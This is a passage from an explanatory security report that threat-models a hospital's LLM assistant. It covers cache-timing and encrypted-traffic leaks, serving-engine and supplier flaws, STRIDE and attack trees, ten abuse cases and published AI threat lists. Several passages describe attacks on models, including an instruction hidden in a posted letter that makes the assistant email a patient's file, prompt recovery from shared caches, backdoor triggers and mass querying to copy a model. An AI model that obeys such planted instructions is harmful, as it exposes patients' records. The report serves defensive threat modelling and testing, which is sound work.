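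The victims had to wait because the part of the engine that drives everyone's work kept losing its turn on the processor, not simply because they were queued behind a long request. The server stayed up and reported no error, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have seen nothing wrong. The exact factor was measured on one engine and one small model and probably would not carry over to a large provider. More generally, the hospital's own request limits protect it only from its own users, because other customers' requests reach the same engine without passing through the hospital's application.

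### Shared caches

A serving engine finds stored keys and values by means of a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. *Governing the KV Cache* gives the usual construction, in which the engine cuts the prompt into blocks and chains their hashes:

h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

H is the hash function. Each hash includes the one before it, so two prompts share a stored block only if all their text up to the end of that block is identical. Because the formula does not include the sender's identity, a match may come from any customer. If the engine adds an account-specific value to h₀, every later hash changes too, so that one value is enough to separate customers.

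Wu and colleagues tested how much a user with no special access could learn from such matches, using the model Llama2-13B on a single A100 processor. The simulated engine served requests with longer matches first, so the order of the replies revealed the matches and let the attacker rebuild other people's prompts one token at a time. When the attacker knew the template, they recovered all or part of the user's input in 99 percent of cases on average. The success rate was 98 percent for recovering an unknown template and 95 percent with no background knowledge. In this setting, customers could learn each other's prompts without reading each other's memory, so operators can no longer assume that blocking access to memory keeps prompts private.

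Commercial services had the same weakness. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues compared response times for new and repeated prompts at 17 providers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all users for at least one model. OpenAI shared its cache among all users for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for searching, but not for the chat model the researchers tested. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes.

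*Where the Savings Go* reports that by November 2026 commercial services limited their caches to one organisation, workspace or account. This closes the easiest route for attacks between unrelated customers, provided that each customer has a separate account with the provider. Resellers and relay services can undo the separation by sending many customers' requests under one identity. *KeyPooling* (2026) traced the identities that five gateways passed on, and found that an inner gateway could overwrite the label an outer gateway used to separate customers. A hospital that buys access through a reseller should therefore ask how the reseller identifies it to the provider.

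Separate caches waste work, so researchers have also proposed a single shared cache that hides its matches by making fast replies look like slow ones. *Where the Savings Go* explains why this is not enough. When a match saves the engine time on one request, every request queued behind it starts that much earlier. An attacker can detect the shift by timing their own requests, even if those requests have nothing to do with the secret text.

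The paper measures an attacker's success as an *advantage*, the probability of answering "cached" when a text is cached minus the probability of the same answer when it is not. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. On one vLLM instance that replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attacker has to know the candidate text and test it when no other request arrives, and finding such a moment gets harder as traffic grows.

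Random delays help only if they are very long. On an idle engine, they had to average 9 to 16 times the shift to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. The paper also proves that no scheme can avoid the trade-off between leakage and the benefit customers get from each other's cached text. If the provider tolerates a leakage of ε, a customer's benefit from text that k other accounts wrote is at most of order kε. With no leakage, customers get no such benefit and only the provider saves money.

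The remaining case is the hospital's patients and staff, who share one account. Only the application knows which of them is asking, so it would have to supply a separate value for each person or group. Because the hashes are chained, giving each patient a different value at h₀ prevents the engine from reusing one patient's copy of the standing instructions for the next. One shared value for staff and a separate value for each patient might be a sensible compromise, since staff already have wider access to the files.

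### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is or when it arrives. With the usual ciphers, an encrypted message is longer than the original by a small, fixed amount. Many services stream a reply in pieces as small as one token, so someone watching the network traffic sees a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the text.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether packet sizes and timing alone reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the resulting traffic. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations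 that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged).

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, as might be the case for someone who monitors a whole network. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 percent when the attacker caught 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. Several of those models drop to 10.5 percent precision when the attacker tries to catch half of the targets, which corresponds to about four false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. If the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,300, a single false alarm would account for that drop. The 100 percent figure may therefore mean only that no false alarm occurred in a sample of that size. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

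The finding means that, even when the hospital's provider is honest, an attacker on the network who cannot read the letters may still be able to tell what a conversation is about. Flow 1 is probably the most exposed, because a patient may use the assistant over café Wi-Fi and the topic alone can be sensitive. The study did not test how well a classifier separates one medical question from another, which would matter most here.

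Random padding, decoy packets and sending five tokens at a time each reduced the score by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on models that were hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most other models. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think that what remains is probably not a practical risk with current techniques. More simply, the hospital's application could wait for the complete reply before sending anything to the patient. An observer of flow 1 would then see only the total length and the delay, but the patient would wait longer for the first word.

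### Serving software

Flaws in a serving engine can make an answer depend on other people's requests, though users assume it depends only on their own prompt. The fuzzing study found seven flaws in vLLM and SGLang that corrupted stored state or broke the isolation between requests. The engines' developers confirmed all seven. One flaw made the engine reuse stale keys and values from another request. Sometimes the victim got a confident answer with a wrong value copied from that request. In other cases, the model's reasoning grew longer or never finished.

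At the hospital, such a flaw could put one patient's dose into another patient's email. The output filter would not flag the email, because the reply would look normal and the nurse's prompt would contain the right letter. Staff would notice the error only by comparing the email with the letter. The study triggered the flaw with valid requests that overlapped in unusual ways, and ordinary traffic may sometimes overlap in the same way without an attacker. A threat model that lists only deliberate attacks on the engine would leave out these accidental cases, which do the same harm.

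Across all classes, the study reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers have confirmed 10. Two are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The searches lasted only hours and used a model with half a billion parameters, so the count is better evidence of how little anyone had tested for this kind of failure than of how many flaws a mature deployment contains.

### Weights and suppliers

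A provider has to load the weights from files it receives, so a malicious supplier can try to crash or take over the loading program. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, looked for a flaw that would allow this in the loader for GGUF, a common file format for models that people run on their own machines. In 24 hours and more than 12 million automated test runs, they found no crash and no malformed file that loaded successfully, which is consistent with the usual assumption that a loader rejects bad files.

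The result covers only malformed files. A well-formed file can contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and no loader would detect this.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the code that suppliers provide to run the model. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied parts of it from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Anyone who could send a message to this code could run programs on the server.

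Meta fixed its version of the flaw in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA fixed theirs in May 2025, and Modular followed in June 2025. When Oligo published its account in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

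The flaw undermined the assumptions that an engine's internal ports receive messages only from the engine's own parts, and that customers spread their risk by using products from different makers. Using different makers does not help if their products share code. Oligo found thousands of such ports open to the internet, and some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many of the rest may have nothing to do with AI, and an open port does not prove that the software behind it has the flaw. Oligo also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that detects this kind of attack. The patches from Meta, vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular are better evidence of the flaw than the number of open ports.

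### Tools

If a malicious instruction succeeds, a chatbot produces bad text, but an assistant with tools may read, write or send something. The hospital's system has this added risk at flow 11 because of its email tool. Developers may mistakenly treat the model's output there as if their own program had generated it.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models, some with a model in the loop and others in the wider ecosystem of model software. These cases show that a well-trained model does not guarantee that the software around it is safe. The collection does not measure what share of tools is vulnerable, so the hospital cannot derive a probability from it.

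The hospital should look at what the tool can do as well as what the prompt says it does. Suppose the prompt describes a tool that sends emails, but the tool logs in with an account that can also read the hospital's mailbox and change its forwarding rules. An error in the tool could then expose every message in the mailbox, even though the diagram shows only one outgoing arrow.

### Logs and other leftovers

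The diagram shows only the four stores its author knew about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested software for running models on personal computers to find other places where prompts remain. They put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched for it after the model replied.

Markers survived in the serving program's memory because parsing, templates and other steps had each made copies. Wiping memory after use removed some of the copies but not all. Chat applications could also save prompts to disk as readable text. In the llama.cpp engine, a client with a valid login could restore someone else's conversation in all 200 trials, because the engine checked that the client was allowed to connect but not that the conversation was theirs.

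These results matter for a hospital that distrusts its provider and is considering running a model itself. Doing so removes the provider from flows 5 and 10 but makes the hospital responsible for flows 6 to 9, including any flaws in the software, and for keeping the server off the public internet. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable endpoints for Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The study tested consumer software, so a hospital with a professionally managed server might do better. It would still need to find out where the copies are, because a policy that deletes logs after 30 days does not delete a chat history on a ward computer.

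### Starting from components or from assets

A team that works through a diagram starts from components, and it can apply a checklist such as STRIDE to each one. It could instead start from the assets and ask what an attacker might do to them. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, set out a method of this kind at Intel:

1. For each asset inside the product, record what an attacker could do to it, such as read it, change it or only add to it.
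2. For each asset that comes from outside, such as a rented model, record what an attacker might already have done to it, and give reasons for anything ruled out.
3. Break each known attack down into the capabilities it requires.
4. Put an attack in scope if the first two lists contain every capability it needs.
5. Choose defences.

The main example is a backdoor in an advertisement filter. The attack works only if the attacker can both add examples to the training data and submit an advertisement that contains the trigger. At the hospital, someone who wants to steal a file by sending a letter must be able to add text to the index and receive email from the assistant. Restricting the email tool to addresses on file stops strangers from receiving its email, but not an insurer whose address is on file. The team should therefore record capabilities separately for each attacker.

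Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed the asset method as an alternative to starting from attacks, such as those in the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. A team that starts from attacks has to re-examine the whole product for each new one, including parts it cannot see inside. With the asset method, the team examines its product once and checks each new attack against the same lists, which is an advantage when new attacks appear every month. However, the paper demonstrates the method on one document-retrieval system and does not test whether it finds more threats than other methods.

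Teams that start from components tend to miss harm that no single component causes. The forged letter with the false dose is an example, since every component handles it correctly. A team that had listed "the correct dose" as an asset would have asked who can influence it. Microsoft, which also recommends starting with assets, observes that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust and correctness.

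A threat model that starts from a list of assets tends to miss by-products that nobody values. The retrieval example in *Threat Modeling for AI* lists seven critical assets, including source documents, user questions and generated responses, but not the key-value cache. Few people would list the delay before the first token or the size of an encrypted packet as assets. Both can reveal a user's question, but only a team that already knew how the serving engine works would make the connection.

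The second step of the method also has a weakness. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow a team to trust an outside component more if its producer is a large company or if many people use it. They are thinking mainly of models, and the same reasoning can badly mislead a team that applies it to software. The copied flaw that Oligo found affected engines that had many users and came from some of the best-known companies in the field.

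Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their method with attack catalogues. The method also needs a diagram, because its first step relies on an existing analysis of the attack surface. The hospital could draw its 13 flows first and then trace each asset along them. The dose enters with a letter on flow 3 and leaves in an email on flow 12, and nothing along the way compares it with the hospital's prescribing record. A check against that record at flow 11 could catch a forged letter, a value that leaked in from another request, and a reply that a dishonest provider had altered.

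## How are abuse cases found, written down and answered?

The hospital can use a diagram with 13 flows to see where something could go wrong. To know what to fix and test, developers also need descriptions of specific events in which someone's actions cause harm. Researchers developed a way to write these descriptions by adapting the use case, a short account of how a user gets something done with a system.

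### Abuse cases and misuse cases

In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) proposed a method for developers who had to build security features but could not follow the mathematical models that specialists used. They defined an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or another stakeholder.

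The word "complete" means that the harm has to happen. If an attacker only obtains a secret key, that is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to expose a message or change any data. It becomes one if the attacker then posts the key on a public website. "The model obeys an instruction hidden in a letter" is incomplete for the same reason. The hospital has to add steps until a file reaches a stranger, and each added step is another place where it could stop the attack.

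An abuse case also describes the actor's resources, skills and long-term objectives. McDermott and Fox illustrate this with a teaching laboratory that students use over the internet. One of its attackers, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours. Another, the "Nazgul", works for an organisation and may spend 90 days on one attempt. A short encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul.

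Finally, the description gives a range of privileges, from the least needed for the abuse to the most that the team intends to deal with. Someone might read another patient's letter using a stolen administrator's account, but perhaps also using an ordinary patient's login. A team that considered only the administrator's account would miss the need to restrict what a patient's login can reach.

A misuse case is nearly the same as an abuse case. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, define it as a function the system should not allow, or a sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or some other stakeholder. They draw misuse cases in inverted colours on the same diagram as use cases, with lines showing which functions prevent, detect or assist which misuse. McDermott and Fox kept use cases and abuse cases on separate diagrams.

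The written forms differ more. Sindre and Opdahl say less about the attacker and more about the sequence of events, with fields for alternative paths, triggers, preconditions, the worst outcome, and points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse. Preconditions are useful because the misuse fails if any of them is false. In their example, a criminal obtains the password of an online shop's operator, and one precondition is that the operator can log in over the network.

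The lines between use and misuse cases also show how much security risk a function adds. If few patients ask the assistant to send an email, and that function makes two abuse cases possible, the hospital may prefer to drop it.

### Attack trees

An abuse case describes one scenario, while an attack tree collects all the ways to reach one goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and divides it into smaller goals. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. Schneier calls these alternatives OR nodes. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen to the owner and get the owner to say it.

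A small tree for the hospital, with invented prices, looks like this:

- Obtain a particular patient's file, by any one of:
  - a letter, which requires all of:
    - getting the letter into the index ($5)
    - a nurse asking a question that retrieves it ($0)
    - the assistant emailing the letter's author ($0)
  - stealing a nurse's login ($500)
  - bribing an employee ($5,000)

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches, so getting the file costs $5. If the hospital limits the email tool to addresses on file, a stranger can no longer use the letter, and the price rises to $500. The file is still obtainable, and the hospital should work on logins next. The same happens with Schneier's safe. If the owner of the combination earns more, so that a bribe costs $80,000 instead of $20,000, the cheapest attack without special equipment rises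 only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the owner is now cheaper.

Trees can also correct mistaken ideas about what is vulnerable. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, once argued about how long its keys should be. In Schneier's tree, key length hardly matters, because recording what someone types is much easier than breaking even the shorter keys.

According to O'Reilly's *Attack Trees*, teams can use an attack tree to find threats, to organise threats they found some other way, or both. How well a tree works for finding threats depends heavily on which goals the team chooses, because nobody will draw a tree for a goal that nobody has thought of.

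### STRIDE, one element at a time

STRIDE is less dependent on imagination. It is a checklist of six kinds of threat:

- *spoofing*, pretending to be someone or something else
- *tampering*, changing data or software without permission
- *repudiation*, doing something and plausibly denying it
- *information disclosure*, showing data to people who should not see it
- *denial of service*, making the system unavailable or too slow to use
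- *elevation of privilege*, gaining rights that one should not have

Microsoft's teams first asked how each STRIDE category applied to each element of their diagrams, which proved haphazard. *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recounts that they then noticed some threats make sense only for some kinds of element. For example, elevation of privilege doesn't apply to a data store, which has no privileges to raise. Logs need an extra question about repudiation, since an attacker may flood a log to hide an action. Microsoft condensed the rules into a chart for teaching developers and testers to identify threats from a diagram (*STRIDE chart*, 2007).

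For the hospital's diagram, the rules give 88 questions:

| Element | Threats to consider | Number in the diagram | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 5 | 30 |
| Store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; for logs, also repudiation | 4, of which 1 holds logs | 13 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 13 | 39 |

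The count is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram in *Threat Modeling*. Every store should have someone who writes to it and someone who reads it, and data should enter a store only through a process. The hospital's diagram breaks both rules. It shows records going into the logs but nobody reading them, and it shows letters going straight from the correspondent into the index, although someone at the scanning desk has to put them there. Correcting these faults would add questions.

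Most of the questions turn up threats that don't matter, so the useful work is deciding which ones do. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* finds at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and says that many or most of them don't matter. For example, if a component treats every caller the same, it makes no difference who the caller claims to be.

The hospital could start with the questions it cannot answer. Of the 88 questions, 36 concern the provider's gateway, engine, filter, cache and weights, and the four flows among them. The hospital can turn these into a few demands in its contract, which leaves 52 questions.

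Eight of the 52 questions are about tampering and disclosure on flows 1, 2, 5 and 10. Encrypted connections address all eight, except for what the size and timing of messages reveal. Other questions overlap, since a false correspondent, tampering on flow 3 and tampering with the index can all describe the same forged letter. The hospital can also dismiss some threats if it gives a reason. For example, denial of service on flow 3 makes a letter enter the index late, but the post already causes such delays.

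W3C advises authors to keep the threats that shaped the design, put the most important ones first, and avoid huge tables that readers cannot absorb. If a team rules a threat out of scope, it should record that as a scope decision, not a response, because nobody has done anything about the threat.

Even 88 good answers would not prove the system safe. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that a system built from spoofing-resistant components will itself resist spoofing, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined into a larger one.

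### When every request is permitted

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that three competitors had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, fewer than 700 per account on average, and to improve their own models with the answers. Opening the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but a single exchange could look much like any other customer's. The figures come from Anthropic, which had the account records but also competes with the companies it accused.

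STRIDE handles this badly because its closest question is whether someone can obtain information they should not see. For any single exchange the answer is no, since the service sells the reply. The harm comes from the replies taken together and from what the buyer does with them. Sindre and Opdahl had noticed long before that attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions, and they recommend checking which ordinary use cases each misuse case relies on.

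An abuse case for mass querying has to state the number of queries and their purpose. A filter that judges one request at a time is not enough, so the provider also has to look for patterns across accounts. Someone copying the model can still spread the queries over more accounts or more months.

The hospital has no model of its own to steal, but its files are vulnerable to the same kind of abuse. A nurse who is allowed to open any file on the ward could copy all of them by asking a series of questions that each seem reasonable.

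Copying a model is a threat *to* a system, because the owner loses something of value. W3C, drawing on Shostack, distinguishes this from a threat *through* a system, in which someone uses the system to harm another person. For example, a patient might get the assistant to send an alarming medical message to a former partner. The assistant, the email tool and the network all work as designed, and the former partner may never have used the assistant. A team that works only from the six STRIDE categories will probably miss this case, because those categories correspond to properties of the system, such as integrity and availability.

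The distinction helps people think of possible events rather than classify them, and one event can belong on both sides. For example, a forged letter makes the hospital's index inaccurate and harms a patient as a result.

### Starting from the harm

Teams can also start from harms to people and society, then work back to the parts of the technology, its design or its deployment that make those harms possible. W3C staff and colleagues described this method in December 2026. They developed it for government-issued digital identity documents. When they reviewed their security and privacy analysis, they felt that it still left out some of the effects on people.

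One difficulty in writing down abuse cases is that people tend to express social harms in words such as "dignity" and "fairness", which engineers cannot put directly into a specification. In an October 2025 workshop described by Onofri and Corti, participants started from an existing list of harms from identity systems and used Lego bricks to model the threats behind them. Lawyers, engineers and others could point to the models as they discussed which technical or administrative assumptions allowed the harm. A later workshop in Berlin used the same method, and its results went into W3C's threat model for decentralized credentials. Neither workshop's account includes a comparison with a conventional analysis of the same system.

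At the hospital, the starting point might be a patient who loses a job offer because the employer has learned of an illness. The next step is to work out how the employer could have learned of it. One possibility is that the patient needed proof of an appointment and a receptionist asked the assistant to email it. The assistant had the clinic's letter in its prompt and mentioned the cancer clinic in the email. There was no attacker, and the email went to the correct address. The harm was possible because the assistant could write a routine confirmation in its own words, and fixed wording would remove that condition.

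Some harms do not fit the abuse case format. McDermott and Fox require an abuse case to involve an interaction with the system, but a patient who cannot use the assistant never interacts with it. The hospital should record that threat separately, with its own response, such as keeping the telephone line open.

### Ten abuse cases for the hospital assistant

The responses below use W3C's four categories: eliminate, reduce, transfer and accept. The tests follow McDermott and Fox's suggestion that a team with the same skills and resources as the actor should try to carry out the abuse.

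When a test depends on what the model writes, passing it once proves little, because the model may behave differently next time. Even if 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could be about 1 percent, since an attack with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore check ordinary software, such as the email tool, wherever they can.

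#### 1. A posted letter makes the assistant email a patient's file

- Actor: someone who can post a letter but has no login.
- Precondition: the letter enters the index, and the email tool accepts any address.
- Steps: the author hides an instruction in a letter about the patient. A nurse asks for a summary of recent letters, and the assistant emails the file to the author.
- Asset: the patient's file.
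- Response: reduce. The tool accepts only addresses on the patient's record, and a staff member approves each message.
- Remaining threat: an insurer whose address is on the record could do the same, and a tired approver might miss it.
- Test: put letters that ask for an email to a test mailbox into a copy of the index. Ask everyday questions about them, and also send the tool that address directly. It must refuse every time.

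#### 2. A forged clinic letter changes a dose

- Actor: someone who has seen a genuine letter from the heart clinic.
- Precondition: nobody checks who sent a letter before it enters the index.
- Steps: the forger posts a letter with a false dose. The assistant reads it correctly and emails the false dose to the family doctor.
- Asset: the correct dose.
- Response: reduce. The application compares every dose in an outgoing email with the prescribing record and stops the email if they differ.
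- Remaining threat: the record may not yet contain a new prescription.
- Test: file forged letters for invented patients, with some doses in words and some in tables, and count the false doses that get out.

#### 3. A patient reads someone else's letter

- Actor: a patient with an ordinary login.
- Precondition: the application searches the whole index, no matter who is asking.
- Steps: the patient asks about a neighbour by name, and the search puts the neighbour's letter into the prompt.
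- Asset: other patients' letters.
- Response: eliminate. The application searches only the files that this user may open.
- Remaining threat: staff may have filed a letter under the wrong patient.
- Test: give two invented patients letters with unique phrases, let each ask for the other's, and search the assembled prompts for the phrases. The replies alone are not enough, because the model may happen to leave the phrase out.

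#### 4. An employee collects files one permitted question at a time

- Actor: an employee with wide access and a buyer for the data.
- Precondition: the assistant answers any number of questions about patients whom the employee may look up.
- Steps: the employee asks about a few dozen patients per shift for months and copies the answers.
- Asset: the files as a collection.
- Response: reduce. The hospital compares each employee's questions with admissions and appointments, and asks for a reason if they don't match.
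- Remaining threat: the employee can still copy the files of patients on their own ward.
- Test: replay a slow collector's questions from a test account and count the files it reads before anyone reacts.

#### 5. A patient times replies to learn what others have asked

- Actor: a patient who can write a simple program.
- Precondition: all the hospital's users share one key-value cache.
- Steps: the patient guesses someone's question, sends it and measures how soon the reply starts.
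- Asset: the privacy of patients' questions.
- Response: reduce. The application supplies a separate cache value for each patient and one for all staff.
- Remaining threat: staff can still time one another's questions.
- Test: send a long text from one patient's test account. From a second account, send the same text and a new one of equal length, repeat this with several hundred texts, and compare the delays.

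#### 6. Another customer stalls the serving engine

- Actor: another customer of the provider.
- Precondition: the customer's requests run on the same engine as the hospital's.
- Steps: the customer sends valid requests in a pattern that keeps the engine busy, and the hospital's prompts wait.
- Asset: the availability of the assistant.
- Response: transfer. The contract requires the provider to isolate its customers and pay for outages. Staff also keep a way to search the letters directly.
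- Remaining threat: the payment does not bring a nurse's answer any sooner.
- Test: disconnect the provider during a drill and time how long a nurse needs to find a particular letter.

#### 7. Someone at the provider reads the prompts

- Actor: an employee of the provider, an intruder on its machines, or an official with a court order.
- Precondition: the engine needs readable prompts.
- Steps: the actor copies prompts from memory or from logs.
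- Asset: patients' letters.
- Response: reduce, then accept. The application removes names and sends only the relevant paragraphs, and a named manager accepts the rest in writing.
- Remaining threat: a rare disease and a date may identify a patient without a name.
- Test: give a sample of the shortened prompts to someone outside the project and count the patients they can identify from public information.

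#### 8. An employee denies having approved an email

- Actor: an employee who approved a harmful message.
- Precondition: staff share an unlocked computer, or the log overwrites its oldest entries when it is full.
- Steps: the employee approves the message in a colleague's session, or creates traffic until the entry disappears.
- Asset: a reliable record of who did what.
- Response: reduce. Each approval requires the employee's own badge, and a second store that ward staff cannot change keeps a copy of every entry.
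- Remaining threat: someone can borrow a badge.
- Test: approve a message in a copy of the system, fill the log, and look for the approval.

#### 9. A patient writes to someone in the hospital's name

- Actor: a patient with a grudge.
- Precondition: patients can ask the assistant to send emails.
- Steps: the patient gets the assistant to send a frightening message to a former partner, whose address is still on file as an emergency contact.
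- Asset: the recipient's peace of mind and the hospital's reputation.
- Response: eliminate. The patients' version of the assistant has no email tool.
- Remaining threat: the patient can paste the assistant's wording into a private email.
- Test: send a correctly formatted request for the email tool from a patient's session. It must fail.

#### 10. A routine confirmation reveals an illness

- Actor: a receptionist who means no harm.
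- Precondition: the assistant words the message itself and has the clinic's letter in its prompt.
- Steps: the receptionist asks the assistant to confirm an appointment to a patient's employer, and the assistant names the clinic.
- Asset: the patient's privacy and job.
- Response: eliminate. Confirmations use fixed wording with only a name, a date and a time.
- Remaining threat: the employer still learns that the patient went to hospital.
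- Test: request confirmations for invented patients at every clinic and search them for clinics, drugs and diagnoses.

### Putting the cases in order

The hospital cannot do all of this at once, so it has to choose an order. Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate scores for this purpose by combining attack trees with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. They first score how easy each step of an attack is:

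E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on how close the attacker must get, AC on how complicated the attack is, PR on the privileges required, and UI on whether a legitimate user must act. An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges or action by a legitimate user scores 3.89, the maximum. For each step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi take these values from a similar catalogued flaw.

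A higher score means an easier step, so an OR node takes the highest score among its branches and an AND node takes the lowest. A complete path combines preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, with an execution step, and the path's score is the lower of the two. In the healthcare assistant example, the five preconditions for prompt injection score between 2.07 and 3.89. Because the preconditions are alternatives, the highest score counts. The execution step also scores 3.89, so the path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm and rounding up gives 7.5.

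The scores also let a team compare defences. Safeguards on the prompts alone lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22. Protecting all five preconditions, with measures such as stronger logins and better-secured computers, lowers it to 1.62. Combining both and adding human approval still gives 1.62, because the preconditions now limit the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a practical advantage, since it helps a team avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They rate human approval at the highest of their four cost levels, but still see value in it as a last safeguard for important clinical actions.

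The hospital should be careful with these numbers. The five preconditions are a hijacked user, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen key and an interception on the network. Someone who posts a letter needs none of them, so the measures that lower the score to 1.62 would not hinder abuse case 1. If the hospital added "someone posts a letter" as an easy sixth precondition, the protected path would score 2.22. Even this is too low, because a rule rates the execution step as complicated if at least half of the preconditions are, so better-protected laptops make a hidden instruction in a letter appear harder to carry out.

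The scores also depend on assumptions about how well defences work. Marking untrusted text in the prompt, a safeguard at the lowest cost level, changes the complexity from low to high. So does any other safeguard the team labels the same way, so a weak safeguard and a strong one can receive the same score. Monitoring leaves the score unchanged because it does not make a single attack harder. The calculation would therefore show no benefit for abuse case 4, where monitoring is the main response.

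Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge another problem with using the method to rank different attacks. Many of their paths score about 7.5 because they chose attacks that are easy to carry out over a network and gave each goal one kind of serious harm, so the sum is often 3.89 + 3.60. They recommend using the scores for comparison and warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks or the same remedy.

W3C's guide treats scoring as optional. It tells groups to identify threats and harms first, then decide how to respond, using scores only where they help with the decision, for example when a threat forces a difficult trade-off. This order seems better for the hospital, because abuse cases 3, 9 and 10 need modest changes to its own software, which it can make straight away without scoring. A calculation is more useful for choosing between several expensive defences against the same attack, provided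 that the attack tree includes every way to carry out the attack.

A team can also use a ranking to decide how much evidence each response needs. McDermott and Fox suggest dividing the testing and review budget this way, since an informal code review is weaker evidence than a formal proof. The hospital might accept a short inspection for the missing email tool in case 9, but the dose check in case 2 deserves months of testing with real letters, because a mistake there could kill someone.

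## What do the published lists of AI threats contain?

The hospital derived its ten abuse cases from its own diagram. It can check them against public lists of what has gone wrong, or could go wrong, in other people's systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes one list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and another for agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS Open, publishes a risk map.

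| List | Edition | Entries | Unit | Who admits entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | August 2026 | 10 | Risks of several kinds | Practitioners, by a vote that OWASP combines with incident data |
| OWASP, agents | December 2025 | 10 | Risks of several kinds | Expert contributors |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updated continually | 84 techniques in early 2026 | Attack techniques | MITRE, which also takes outside submissions |
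| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025, with a new draft in November 2026 | 23 attacks | Attacks, grouped mainly by goal | Its authors, who invite public comment |
| Coalition for Secure AI, risk map | Updated continually | 15 at the start | Risks, with the components they affect | Contributors to an open repository |

Some entries are *weaknesses*, such as an email tool with too much freedom. Others are *attack techniques*, such as hiding an instruction in a letter, or *harms*, such as the disclosure of a file. A complete abuse case usually contains all three, so it may match several entries in one list.

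### OWASP's two lists

The LLM list is in its third edition. Hundreds of practitioners contribute to it, and OWASP runs the work through named leaders and open meetings. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked contributors' votes on the ranking against recorded incidents for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing vendor Invicti, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found 6,639 detailed enough to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

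The last column below is a reading of each entry, not OWASP's own label.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Technique |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Harm |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Weakness |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Where an attack enters |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Technique |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Weakness |
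| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Harm |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Harm |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Weakness |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Weakness |

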